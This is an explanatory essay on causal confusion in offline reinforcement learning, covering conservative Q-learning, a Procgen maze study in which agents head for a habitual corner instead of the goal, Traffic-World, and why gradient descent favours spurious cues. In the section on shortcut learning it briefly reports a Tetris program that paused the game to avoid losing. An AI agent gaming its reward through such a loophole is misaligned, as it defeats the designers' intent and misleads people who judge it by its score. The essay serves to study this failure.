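# Causal confusion in offline reinforcement learning: how skewed training data teaches agents to rely on the wrong cue

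## Learning to act from a fixed dataset, and what causal confusion is

A program learns to reach a goal object in a maze using only recordings of earlier games, without playing during training. In all but a few of the recordings, the object lies in the top-right corner. After training, the program can navigate new mazes, but it tends to head for the top-right corner even when the object is on the other side of the maze.

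Researchers call this fault causal confusion. It occurs when a policy (a learned rule for choosing actions) relies on a feature that is correlated with reward, or with an expert's actions, in the training data but does not cause it. Gupta, Rudner and colleagues (2023), in *Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, built the maze case to study it. They also mention a more worrying example from self-driving research, in which agents stop at every pedestrian crossing, even an empty one, because crossings and pedestrians usually appear together.

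### Rewards, policies and Q-functions

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, to choose actions that bring in reward. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, which in the maze is an image of the walls, the goal object and the agent's own position. It then takes an action, such as moving in some direction, and receives a number, the reward, along with the next state. The state, action, reward and next state make up one transition. An episode is a complete run of transitions, such as one attempt at a maze. The policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and the aim of training is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward. A discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives these definitions in full.

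Many algorithms get at the policy indirectly, through a Q-function. Q(s, a) is an estimate of the total discounted reward the agent will collect if it takes action a in state s and acts well from then on. Given a good Q-function, choosing an action is easy: take the one with the highest value. To learn the values, the algorithm compares each estimate with a Bellman target y, which it computes from a single transition:

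y = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over all actions a′ available in s′. The gap between y and the current estimate Q(s, a) is the temporal-difference error, or TD error, and training adjusts the network to reduce the square of this error. Suppose reaching the object gives a reward of 10 and γ is 0.9. The final move has a target of 10. The move before it gets no immediate reward, so its target is 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the one before that has a target of 8.1. Value spreads backwards from the reward one transition at a time. A weakness of this method is that the target includes the network's own estimate of the next state's value, so an error in that estimate carries over to Q(s, a).

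Behavioural cloning uses no rewards. It trains a network to predict an expert's recorded actions from what the expert observed, much as an image classifier learns to predict labels from pictures. It is the simplest kind of imitation learning, and it depends on having a good expert to copy.

Offline reinforcement learning also starts from recordings, but the recordings include rewards, and the aim is to learn the policy that earns the most reward, which may be better than whatever produced the data. The agent cannot act in the environment during training. This makes the method useful in fields like medicine, where hospitals hold many records of past treatment and letting a partly trained policy treat patients would be unacceptable.

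### Why untried actions look too good

To do better than the recorded behaviour, the learner has to judge actions that nobody took. Levine and colleagues describe this as answering "what if" questions. The learner tends to overestimate the value of these actions because the Bellman target uses the highest estimated value.

A state might have four possible moves, each truly worth 5, with only one of them in the recordings. The network has learned the value 5 for the recorded move, but it has to extrapolate for the other three and estimates them at 2, 5 and 8. These errors average zero, but the target for the previous state uses the highest estimate, 8. The inflated value then spreads back to earlier states just as a real reward would.

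Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, called the underlying mistake extrapolation error and explained why it does lasting damage offline. An agent that can act will try an overrated action, get a lower reward than it predicted and correct its estimate, but an offline agent can't make this correction because it never tries the action. In one experiment, two agents trained side by side on identical transitions, but only one of them generated the transitions by acting. The other did much worse in every trial. In another experiment, the data came entirely from an expert. The offline agent soon came to prefer actions with inflated values over the expert's actions, and it failed to learn the task.

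Conservative Q-learning, or CQL, is a widely used repair, and it is the algorithm in the maze study. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, added a penalty to the usual training objective. In the version for a finite set of actions, the network minimizes

½ · E[(Q(s, a) − y)²] + α · E[log Σ exp Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where E is an average over the dataset, a is the recorded action, and the sum runs over every available action a′.

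The squared term is the ordinary TD error. The logarithm of summed exponentials is a smooth approximation of the maximum, so minimizing it pushes down the highest action-value estimates. Subtracting Q(s, a) counteracts this for the recorded action and keeps its value up. The coefficient α sets the weight of this penalty relative to the TD error. In the four-move example, the bracketed term is about 3.1. If the untried move's estimate drops from 8 to 4, the term falls to about 0.9, so minimizing the loss favors lowering the estimate that caused the problem.

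Kumar and colleagues proved that, with α large enough, the policy's expected value under the learned Q-function does not exceed its true value. The guarantee applies only to this average, so the values of individual actions can still be overestimated. The method can also be too pessimistic. In *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Oh (2026) try to reduce this pessimism by using targets that span several recorded steps instead of one.

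CQL does not directly address causal confusion. Its penalty compares actions within a state, regardless of which part of the image the value estimates depend on. Moves towards the top-right corner are common in the recordings, so the penalty does little to lower their estimated value. The state is unusual, however, because the object is in an uncommon place in the maze. Kumar and colleagues point out that a policy may encounter unfamiliar states in use, even though training never evaluates the Q-function on such states.

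### A feature that predicts reward without causing it

Gupta and colleagues explain causal confusion with two events, X and Y, that an agent observes whenever it receives a reward. The reward depends on Y alone, but the agent may attribute it to X and Y together. The table below describes the maze in terms of X and Y, with invented counts for 100 recorded moments.

| Agent is in the corner (X) | Agent is at the goal object (Y) | Reward | Moments |
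|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 10 | 48 |
| no | no | 0 | 48 |
| yes | no | 0 | 2 |
| no | yes | 10 | 2 |

A learner that used only the corner to predict the reward would be right 96 times out of 100, even though the corner has no influence on the reward. When the agent is at the object, the reward is 10 both inside and outside the corner, and when the agent is not at the object, the reward is always 0. An intervention, meaning a change that someone makes from outside to see what depends on it, would show that the reward depends on the object and not the corner. If the object were moved to another square, the reward would move with it, and an agent placed in an empty corner would receive no reward.

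The corner is therefore the spurious cue, the feature wrongly relied on, and the object is the true cue. In a fixed-goal episode, the object is in its usual corner, so both cues lead to the same moves. In a varied-goal episode, the object is at a random position, so the cues usually lead to different moves. A skewed dataset combines many fixed-goal episodes with a few varied-goal ones. If the bottom two rows of the table were missing, no learner could tell the columns apart from the data alone. The maze recordings include a few examples of those rows, so they do contain the information needed to get the answer right.

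*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders (2024)*, a survey, distinguishes correlations that exist in the world from those that data collection creates. Waterbirds do spend more time near water, so a classifier that relies on the background is using a real correlation. The corner is correlated with reward only because of how the experimenters chose the mazes. The survey advises against calling a spurious feature a "confounder", as some papers do. In causal analysis, a confounder is a variable that influences two others and so makes them correlated, which the corner does not do.

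### Why the fault stays hidden

A policy that goes to the corner earns full reward as long as the object stays there. Problems arise under distribution shift, when the situations encountered in use differ from those in training.

The shift may come from the environment, as when someone moves the object, or from the policy's own actions, which lead it to states that the recorded behaviour never reached. Levine and colleagues analyse how many mistakes this can cause in behavioural cloning. If a cloned policy errs with probability ε in familiar states, the best possible bound on its mistakes over an episode of H steps grows with H²ε, because one early mistake can lead it into unfamiliar states where it keeps making more. If the learner can collect expert labels for the states it reaches itself, the bound grows only with Hε. For 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the two bounds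 are 10 mistakes and 0.1, leaving aside a constant.

This kind of drift can hurt a policy that relies on all the right features, so it is a separate problem from causal confusion. The workshop version of *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* makes this distinction. Earlier remedies gathered new data to reduce the shift, whereas a policy that has learned the true causes should perform well despite it.

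Ordinary testing tends to miss causal confusion. Open-loop evaluation scores a policy's predictions on recorded data, usually a portion held back from training. That portion has the same skew as the training data, so relying on the corner barely lowers the score. Closed-loop evaluation, which lets the policy act and measures what happens, is better, but it also misses the problem if the test mazes keep the object in the corner.

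*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small image classifier trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but when the experimenters broke the link between shape and position, its accuracy fell to that of random guessing. It had learned to use position and ignore shape, and testing it on more pictures with the original arrangement would not have revealed this.

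### Shortcut learning and goal misgeneralization

Papers often use causal confusion, shortcut learning and goal misgeneralization for overlapping cases, and the terms are worth keeping apart.

Causal confusion concerns which feature a policy relies on. The same fault in prediction generally is called shortcut learning. Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on test data resembling the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. One of their examples is a pneumonia detector that recognized which hospital an X-ray came from, partly by a metal token on the scan, and based much of its prediction on that hospital's pneumonia rate. They also apply the term to agents, including a Tetris program that paused the game to avoid losing. The Tetris case is a different fault, because its reward left a loophole, whereas the reward in the maze is correct.

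Prediction and action are not sharply separate. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, used reinforcement learning to train language-model agents on factual questions, where web search helps, and mathematics problems, where it does not. They added an irrelevant tag, made to look like a web-index label, to the factual questions only. The trained agent then searched the web on 40.1% of school mathematics problems with the tag, compared with 0.9% of the same problems without it. Accuracy hardly differed, at 83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without. Checking only the final answers would have missed the fault, which was almost entirely in the agent's choice of action.

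Goal misgeneralization is defined by how an agent behaves. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, apply the term when an agent in a new environment keeps its skills but earns little reward because it acts as though it were pursuing some other objective. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add that the model must be capable of the intended task in the new setting, which they judge by whether a little further tuning would be enough for it to succeed. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) distinguishes goal misgeneralization from goal misspecification, in which the designers reward the wrong thing.

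A failure counts as goal misgeneralization only if the agent still acts competently, as an experiment described by Shah and colleagues illustrates. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order, and during training it could follow a partner that knew the order. When a new partner took a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully and accumulated negative reward, which counts as goal misgeneralization. When the experimenters instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map, which doesn't count because the agent wasn't pursuing any goal.

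A policy can be causally confused without misgeneralizing a goal. For example, a policy that brakes only when the dashboard's brake light is already on relies on the wrong feature, but it is hard to name a goal it is competently pursuing. An agent can also misgeneralize a goal without clear causal confusion. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to open chests in mazes where keys were scarce, then tested it where keys were plentiful, and it kept collecting keys it had no use for. Keys do help to open chests, so it is hard to call them a spurious cue.

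The maze agent fits all three descriptions. It shows causal confusion because it relies on the corner when it should rely on the object. The corner is also a shortcut, like the position of the stars and moons. Finally, the agent navigates difficult mazes well but ends up in the wrong place. This is goal misgeneralization, at least if one accepts that an agent able to reach the corner could readily learn to reach other squares.

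### From imitation learning to offline reinforcement learning

The term "causal confusion" comes from imitation learning. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) showed that giving a cloned policy more information could make it perform worse, because the extra information included correlates of the expert's actions. The body of their longer paper mostly uses "causal misidentification", but "causal confusion" became the more common term.

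An agent that gathers its own experience can test its guesses, but it can still be causally confused. Lyle, Zhang and colleagues (2021) showed in *Resolving Causal Confusion in Reinforcement Learning via Robust Exploration* that an agent that explores too little can stay confused, because it never visits the situations that would let it tell the cues apart. Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, studies a related problem called policy confounding, in which the agent's own habits create correlations that hold only along its usual routes.

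An agent that learns offline cannot even explore. Gupta and colleagues applied the term "causal confusion" to this setting in a 2022 workshop paper, which they presented as the first study of its kind, and published the full version in 2023. The maze was one of their three test environments. They took its central idea from Langosco and colleagues, whose agent had learned by playing in mazes where the object was always in the corner, and added the few recordings in which the object was elsewhere.

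## The maze experiment: 6,000 episodes with one goal position and 200 with varied ones

The maze game comes from Procgen, a collection of 16 simple video games that generate levels at random so that researchers can test an agent on levels it has never played. The player is a mouse looking for a piece of cheese. It can move up, down, left or right, and the mazes range from 3 × 3 to 25 × 25 squares, according to *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which introduced the collection. Reaching the goal earns the only reward, 10, and ends the episode. In the version that *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes, an episode also times out after 500 steps.

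In the study by Gupta and colleagues, the agent starts at the bottom left, diagonally opposite the corner where the goal usually lies.

### Who made the recordings

Gupta and colleagues took their maze agent from Langosco and colleagues, who had trained it for 200 million steps with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method for agents that can act while they learn. Langosco and colleagues trained several maze agents, including the one that ignores the cheese and runs to the corner, and Gupta and colleagues do not specify which they used. They call its recordings expert trajectories, so it was presumably an agent that could find the goal anywhere. A corner-running agent would have failed in most of the varied-goal episodes. In an expert's episodes, the reward arrives at the object and the recorded moves, whose values CQL keeps up, lead towards it, so both indicate that the object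 is the goal.

In the caption to the maze results, Gupta and colleagues report 6,000 fixed-goal episodes and 200 varied-goal ones, and in the main text they say that the goal is at the top right in most episodes. In the appendix on data collection, they reverse the two numbers. This report follows the caption and main text because, with 6,000 varied-goal episodes, the top-right corner would be a poor guide to reward and the dataset would lack the skew the study set out to create.

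This dataset is small. Gupta and colleagues say that episodes in this environment last about 20 to 30 steps, so it contains roughly 124,000 to 186,000 transitions, of which only 4,000 to 6,000 come from varied-goal episodes. The agent that generated the data had trained on more than a thousand times as much experience.

### Training and results under uniform sampling

The learner was CQL with five Q-networks instead of one. All five trained on the same transitions, and the agent took the action with the highest average estimate. Active sampling draws transitions more often when the model is uncertain or wrong about them. Gupta and colleagues needed several networks for this because disagreement among the networks is one measure of uncertainty. They gave the ordinary learner five networks too, to keep the comparison fair.

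That ordinary learner used uniform sampling, so every transition in the dataset was equally likely to enter a training batch. Each gradient step, a small adjustment of the networks' weights, used a batch of 2,048 transitions. If the two kinds of episode were about equally long, a batch held on average 66 transitions from varied-goal episodes and 1,982 from fixed-goal ones.

Gupta and colleagues ran the training nine times with different random seeds and plotted the interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the runs and averages the rest. They tuned the learning rate and similar settings for uniform sampling, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain the results of uniform sampling. After every epoch (a fixed number of gradient steps), they tested the agents on two sets of mazes, one with the goal at the top right and one with the goal at random positions.

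When the goal was at the top right, the uniformly trained agents did about as well as those trained with active sampling, and their reward levelled off between 10,000 and 20,000 gradient steps. They earned less and improved more slowly when the goal was at random positions.

It is hard to say how much less, because Gupta and colleagues show the maze scores only as curves, and their descriptions of the curves don't quite agree. The caption says the actively trained agents achieve a higher reward on random goals, while the main text says both groups level off at similar final rewards and the gain is largely in training speed. Both descriptions could be right if the agents trained with uniform sampling mostly learned more slowly, so that the gap was wide in the middle of training and small by the end. If so, uniform sampling eventually achieves most of the reward possible with this dataset,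 but stopping training early would have produced a much worse agent.

### Causal confusion or too few examples?

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the lower reward on random goals comes from causal confusion about where the goal is. Their evidence is that the agents do well when the goal is at the top right, and that even the lower-scoring ones still reach the top-right corner of hard mazes.

This rules out the explanation that the agents can't navigate. Crossing a hard maze takes skill, and an agent that got stuck against walls would fail on both sets of test mazes. But Gupta and colleagues describe the agents' tendency to go to the corner only qualitatively. They do not report how often an agent went there when the goal was elsewhere, which would be the most direct measure of reliance on the spurious cue.

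The evidence also doesn't rule out that 200 varied-goal episodes are too few to teach an agent to find a goal in an arbitrary place, whether or not the dataset includes 6,000 other episodes with the goal in the corner. The agent would still have learned to reach the corner from those thousands of examples, and it might well go there when the goal is somewhere unfamiliar.

An agent that heads for the corner when the object is elsewhere is causally confused by definition, whatever the cause. The disagreement is about why its reward is low. If the agent could learn from the varied-goal episodes but the fixed-goal ones outweigh them, changing how often training uses each kind should help a great deal. If there are too few varied-goal episodes to learn from at all, someone has to collect more.

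The scarcity of varied-goal episodes is a plausible concern. In *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive*, Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022) trained offline agents on Procgen mazes. After training on 200 mazes, an ordinary offline agent solved 96% of those mazes but only 24% of new ones. After training on 1,000, it solved 75% of new ones. The figures for a conservative variant on new mazes were 23% and 75%. These agents also had more data for each maze, because Ghosh and colleagues recorded transitions from every position, about 500 per maze in the larger dataset. A varied-goal episode in the skewed dataset is a single path of 20 or 30 moves.

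Other work on Procgen supports this finding. In *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Mediratta, You and colleagues (2024) trained several offline methods, including CQL, on recordings from 200 levels of each game. All of them did worse on new levels than an agent that had learned by playing, and plain behavioural cloning beat the offline reinforcement learning methods. Adding levels to the data helped, but adding data without more variety did not. According to *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2023), closing the gap between training and test levels in Procgen takes more than 10,000 levels. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) notes that Maze is one of the two hardest Procgen games to generalize in.

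None of these experiments matches the skewed dataset, though. An agent trained on that dataset sees up to 6,200 different mazes and learns a lot about walls and passages from the 6,000 with a fixed goal, but it sees few examples of goals in different places. Perhaps an agent that already navigates well needs only a few hundred examples to learn that the object marks the destination.

Two further training runs would do much to settle the question. One would use only the 200 varied-goal episodes, and the other would use 6,200 varied-goal episodes, which removes the skew without changing the dataset's size. The table compares their possible scores on random goals with the score of the agent trained on the skewed dataset.

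| 200 varied-goal episodes alone | 6,200 varied-goal episodes | Most natural reading |
|---|---|---|
| better than the skewed dataset | much better | the fixed-goal episodes do harm, as the causal confusion account predicts |
| about the same | much better | varied-goal episodes are too scarce, and the fixed-goal ones make little difference |
| worse | much better | the fixed-goal episodes help with navigation, and may or may not also mislead |
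| about the same or worse | about the same | CQL can't learn the task from this much data, whatever the mix |

The results of Ghosh and colleagues suggest that the third row is the most likely, but it is unfortunately also the least decisive. Dropping the fixed-goal episodes removes the misleading pattern along with most of the practice in navigating. To separate the two effects, an experimenter would also have to record where the agents go when the goal moves. Agents that wander or get stuck lack skill, while those that go past the object to the corner are following the wrong cue.

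Some of the reward on random goals is luck, a problem that recording the routes would also fix. An agent crossing a 3 × 3 maze from bottom left to top right has to pass through at least five of the nine squares, so it will often run into the goal by accident. In the 5 × 5 mazes of *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, even an agent that moved at random usually reached a goal object before time ran out. Langosco and colleagues dealt with this in another game, CoinRun, by working out how often an agent would hit a coin it could not see. Gupta and colleagues give no such baseline for the maze, so their random-goal reward probably makes the agents look less confused than they are.

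My best reading of the maze results would give both explanations a share.

The actively trained agents matched the best reward of the uniformly trained agents in half as many steps. Both groups used the same recordings, so the uniformly trained agents' delay must come partly from the low share of varied-goal transitions in each batch. But if both groups then stopped improving at a similar level, the limit may be how much agents can learn from 200 varied-goal episodes.

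### Traffic-World

The second environment, Traffic-World, includes a control that the maze lacks. It is a small grid with a road, a traffic light and other vehicles. The agent starts at the left, behind the other vehicles, and must pass the light to reach a goal square on the right. Gupta and colleagues adapted the environment from earlier work by Lyle and recorded 7,000 episodes, again using an agent trained with PPO. That agent needed extra rewards for making progress. Without them, it learned to turn on the spot until time ran out, because driving on brought penalties long before it brought any reward.

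Gupta and colleagues made the light less likely to turn red as the agent got closer, so in most episodes it stays green. It turns red in some episodes while the agent is waiting behind another vehicle, and in only a couple while the agent is at the front of the queue. An agent could do well on nearly all of this data by copying the vehicle ahead and ignoring the light.

A tile added to the top-left corner of the image gives the agent an explicit shortcut. It works like a brake light, flashing yellow whenever the leading vehicle is stopped or blocked and staying grey otherwise. Stopping on yellow and driving on grey is the best action at 98% of the recorded data points. The exceptions include moments when the tile is yellow but the agent still has room to move up a square.

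The agent is then tested in four scenarios to see what it relies on. The last column is derived from the rules of the game, not measured.

| Scenario | Tile | Correct behaviour | What an agent that obeys the tile would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| clear road, green light | yellow | drive on | stop |
| clear road, red light | grey | wait | drive through the red light |
| traffic ahead, and the light turns red as the agent reaches it | follows the leading vehicle | queue, then wait at the light | queue correctly, then probably drive through the red light |
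| traffic ahead, light always green | follows the leading vehicle | queue, then drive on | much the same |

Gupta and colleagues trained CQL agents with uniform sampling on two versions of the data, one with the tile in the images and one without. The agents that saw the tile did worse for much of training and took about four times as many gradient steps to reach the same solution. Active sampling removed most of this delay.

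Scarcity can't explain the difference, because examples of the agent facing a red light at the front of the queue were just as rare in the version without the tile. Those few examples were enough to learn from, but adding one redundant feature to the image made learning much slower. This is stronger evidence for causal confusion than anything in the maze results. It also suggests that the confusion can wear off, since the agents that saw the tile eventually learned the right behavior. However, this is a toy environment, and its designers chose a cue that is easy to see and almost always right. In a comparable test on 20 Atari games, they displayed the agent's previous action on the screen, and only a few of the games produced causal confusion.

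### Why ordinary validation stops training too early

A slow recovery helps only if training continues long enough for it to happen. Practitioners often use early stopping, in which they test the model at intervals on held-out cases and keep the version from the point where the score stops improving. These held-out cases usually have the same mix as the training data.

In the maze, that mix would be about 97% fixed-goal episodes. An agent that always succeeds on those and solves 20% of the varied-goal ones would have an overall success rate of 97.4%. If further training raised its success on varied goals to 80%, the overall rate would rise only to 99.4%. A test of 100 episodes would contain about three with varied goals, and chance alone could easily produce a two-point difference.

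Gupta and colleagues note that if their test mazes had followed the training mix, the reward would have appeared to level off between 10,000 and 20,000 gradient steps, as the fixed-goal reward does. Early stopping would then have kept an agent from that stage, when uniformly trained agents were still far behind on random goals. By 10,000 steps of 2,048 transitions each, training has already used every transition in the dataset more than 100 times on average, including those where the goal is not in the corner.

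Training for much longer as a precaution is risky in offline reinforcement learning. Performance often rises and then falls, because training eventually optimizes CQL's penalty at the expense of predicting reward. The training loss doesn't reliably show when this happens. For these reasons, Gupta and colleagues rejected the procedure used in earlier studies of causal confusion, mostly in imitation learning, which trained until the loss was low and then tested the last version of the model.

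Gupta and colleagues instead built test scenarios in which the cues disagree, and trained until the reward on those scenarios stopped rising. In the maze, they scored random goals separately from fixed ones. In Traffic-World, they gave the everyday case only a quarter of the total weight. If each scenario there scored 1 for success and 0 for failure, an agent that always obeyed the tile would average around 0.25, even though its actions would be right at 98% of the recorded data points. Every test used the same scenarios, so a jump in the curve could not come from an easier draw of mazes. To guard against brief spikes, they counted one method as better than another only if it led for at least two tests in a row.

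The approach has two requirements that are easy to meet in a toy environment but hard to meet elsewhere. The designer has to know the spurious cue in advance, because only someone who suspects that the agent relies on the corner would think to move the goal. The agent also has to act in the test scenarios repeatedly during training. It learns only from recordings, but choosing when to stop training requires a simulator, which a hospital with old treatment records does not have. A hospital that knew the cue could hold back some of the records in which the cue fails and score the model only on those. In the maze, that might mean setting aside 50 of the 200 varied-goal episodes, leaving only 150 to learn from.

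## Why training settles on the common cue when the data contain counterexamples

An agent can learn to rely on the corner for two reasons. One is missing information. If the goal were in the same place in every recorded episode, a million more such episodes would not distinguish the corner from the object. The rule the agent learns would then depend on the network and the training method, and only information from outside the dataset could correct a bad result.

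Causal confusion can also occur when the dataset contains the information needed to identify the right cue but training fails to use it. The skewed dataset seems to be an example, since nearly all of its 200 varied-goal episodes contradict the corner rule. Gupta and colleagues note that other researchers had reduced causal confusion just by giving more weight to the informative examples in a fixed dataset, and infer that the confusion may result mainly from the optimization procedure.

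Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that if recordings come from several environments and nothing identifies which is which, the pooled data look exactly like recordings of one average environment. Their example has two environments and three actions, and each action was recorded in only one environment. Two of the actions always earned 1 in the recordings, and the third always earned 0. Averaged over both environments, however, the third action is the best, earning 0.5 while the other two earn 0, and no amount of training on those recordings would reveal this. The maze recordings don't have this problem, because every image shows where the object is.

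A rule can fit every maze recording by sending the agent to the corner in all but 200 specific mazes and listing the correct moves for each of those. The rule is useless in a new maze, but a large network may be able to store it.

### How little of each batch tells the cues apart

An average batch of 2,048 transitions contains about 66 with varied goals, but only some of these help distinguish the two cues. The route to the object often begins with the same moves as the route to the corner, and until the routes branch, the expert moves just as a corner-seeking agent would. If the routes share their first half on average, which is only a guess, about 33 transitions in the batch (1.6%) distinguish the cues.

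Rewards come once every 20 to 30 moves, so the 66 varied-goal transitions include two or three rewards, while the fixed-goal transitions in the same batch include between 66 and 99.

An expert's recordings also contain very few visits to an empty corner. The expert goes to the object and the episode ends there, so it enters an empty corner only if the corner is on the way. The data therefore show that the object gives a reward wherever it is, but they hardly ever show that an empty corner gives none.

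### A worked example with two cues

A small classification problem shows what such a mixture does to training. The label y is +1 or −1. The true cue has the value 0.2y, so it is always right but faint. The spurious cue is y in 97% of cases and −y in the other 3%. The model multiplies the true cue by a weight t and the spurious cue by a weight s, adds the two products, and predicts the sign of the sum. Its margin m, which is positive when the prediction is right, is

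m = 0.2t + s in the common cases, and m = 0.2t − s in the rare ones.

Training uses gradient descent to minimize the average logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m)). Each example's contribution to the update is scaled by 1/(1 + e^m), which is ½ when the weights are zero and shrinks towards zero as the model becomes more confident in the right answer.

When both weights are zero, the gradient has magnitude ½ × 0.2 = 0.1 for the true cue's weight, t, and ½ × (0.97 − 0.03) = 0.47 for the spurious cue's weight, s, so s grows 4.7 times as fast. The cues' effects on the predictions differ even more, because each unit of t adds only 0.2 to the margin. With a step size of 1, the first update adds 0.02 to the margin through the true cue and, in the common cases, 0.47 through the spurious cue.

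Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, give a general condition under which the network learns the spurious cue first. The condition is β_s(2α − 1) > β_c, where α is the share of common cases and β_s and β_c are the strengths of the spurious and true cues. If each cue's size is taken as its strength, the example meets this condition, with 0.94 > 0.2. The two weights would start out growing equally fast only if the spurious cue were right in just 60% of cases. Fazla and Hashemi also prove, for an approximation in which a very wide network behaves like a linear model, that the loss on rare cases at first rises above log 2 (about 0.69), the loss from giving both answers equal probability.

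Now suppose training has reached t = 0 and s = 3. The loss is 0.05 on a common case and 3.05 on a rare one, so the rare cases, 3% of the data, account for about two thirds of the total loss. Yet the pull on t has dropped to 0.015, about a seventh of what it was at the start. The common cases also support the true cue, but their pull has almost vanished because the model already gets them right. Each rare case pulls hard, but there are few of them. The value of s is still rising slowly. If t stayed at zero, s would stop only at log(0.97/0.03), or 3.48, where the pull of the rare cases balances that of the common ones.

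The table follows gradient descent from zero weights, with a step size of 1 and approximate values.

| Steps | True weight t | Spurious weight s | Margin, common cases | Margin, rare cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.1 | −1.9 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 3.2 | 3.5 | −2.8 |
| 500 | 5.8 | 2.6 | 3.7 | −1.4 |
| 1,100 | 10.3 | 2.1 | 4.2 | about 0 |
| 10,000 | 24 | 1.8 | 6.6 | 3.0 |

The model's accuracy reaches 97% after the first step and stays at exactly 97% for roughly 1,100 steps. By step 100, the average loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.11. Stopping training when accuracy levelled off would leave a model that gets every rare case wrong, even though training was slowly fixing the problem.

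Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that when some set of weights classifies every example correctly, gradient descent on the logistic loss converges in direction to the maximum-margin solution, the smallest set of weights that gives every example a margin of at least 1. In this example, the constraints are 0.2t + s ≥ 1 and 0.2t − s ≥ 1. Adding them gives t ≥ 5, so the smallest solution is t = 5 and s = 0, which puts no weight on the spurious cue.

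Training therefore recovers the true cue eventually, but very slowly. Soudry and colleagues show that the distance to the maximum-margin direction typically shrinks only as 1/log(steps). The spurious weight never returns to zero. It settles at about 1.74, while the true weight passes it and keeps growing. Soudry and colleagues also stress that their result is specific to gradient descent, and that adaptive methods such as Adam, which many deep learning projects use, have a different bias.

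### When longer training does not help

The example leaves out the details specific to each data point, which every real dataset has. A maze image shows a particular arrangement of walls that a network can use to recognize the maze.

Suppose 30 of 1,000 training examples are rare cases, and every example carries a mark of size 10 that appears on no other. The model can now rely on the spurious cue and use the individual marks to correct the 30 exceptions. This takes much smaller weights than relying on the faint true cue, so the maximum-margin solution changes to weights of about 0.36 on the true cue and 0.79 on the spurious one. Every training example has a margin of 1, but the model misclassifies a new rare case because it has never seen that case's mark. More training only brings the model closer to this solution.

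Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proved in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that the maximum-margin solution depends more on a spurious cue than on a true cue that is always right if the spurious cue is large enough, the exceptions are few enough and there are enough dimensions of random noise. In their experiment, they trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with 300 input dimensions, where the spurious cue was right 90% of the time. After 50,000 passes through the data, the model classified every training example correctly but scored below 40% on a test set where the spurious cue was usually wrong. They also proved that when there are fewer dimensions than examples, as in this experiment, a linear classifier that gives every example the same margin must rely on the true cue alone. The data were therefore sufficient to learn the true cue,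 and the model failed because of the way the loss rewards large margins.

*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) compares the two situations. Without example-specific noise, the model learned the spurious cue first and later moved to the true one, as in the table. With the noise, it memorized the exceptions and its training loss went to zero, which left no training signal for learning the true cue.

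In Traffic-World, the agents that saw the spurious tile eventually recovered, so memorization can't have blocked them for good. In the maze experiment, both training methods levelled off at similar rewards on random goals. There may have been too few examples, or the agents may have memorized the 200 varied-goal mazes. Running a trained agent in those 200 mazes and in new varied-goal mazes would help show which. If it finds the object in the training mazes but goes to the corner in the new ones, it has memorized the training mazes. If it fails in both, it hasn't learned even the mazes it trained on.

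### Simplicity bias and gradient starvation

In the worked example, the network relies on the spurious cue early in training because that cue is larger. In a real image, size is only part of what makes a cue easy to learn. Neural networks also tend to learn simple functions before complex ones, which is called simplicity bias. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) recounts earlier experiments in which networks relied on a simple feature even when a complex one was more predictive. A fixed position in the image is plausibly a simpler cue than an object the network must first find, though nobody seems to have measured this for the maze.

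*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this idea by treating learning as compression. The learner picks the rule that needs the fewest bits in total, counting both the bits that describe the rule and the extra bits that correct its predictions on the training examples. A spurious cue that fails 3% of the time needs about 0.19 bits of correction per example. If the rule based on the true cue takes 1,000 more bits to describe, it has the lower total only after about 5,100 examples. If the spurious cue failed 10% of the time, this would take only about 2,100 examples.

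Marty and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits with misleading colours. The features that networks relied on changed with the amount of data, as their theory predicts. The theory also implies that, with enough data, a learner may move on from the true cue to complicated background features that improve its predictions slightly but fail in other settings.

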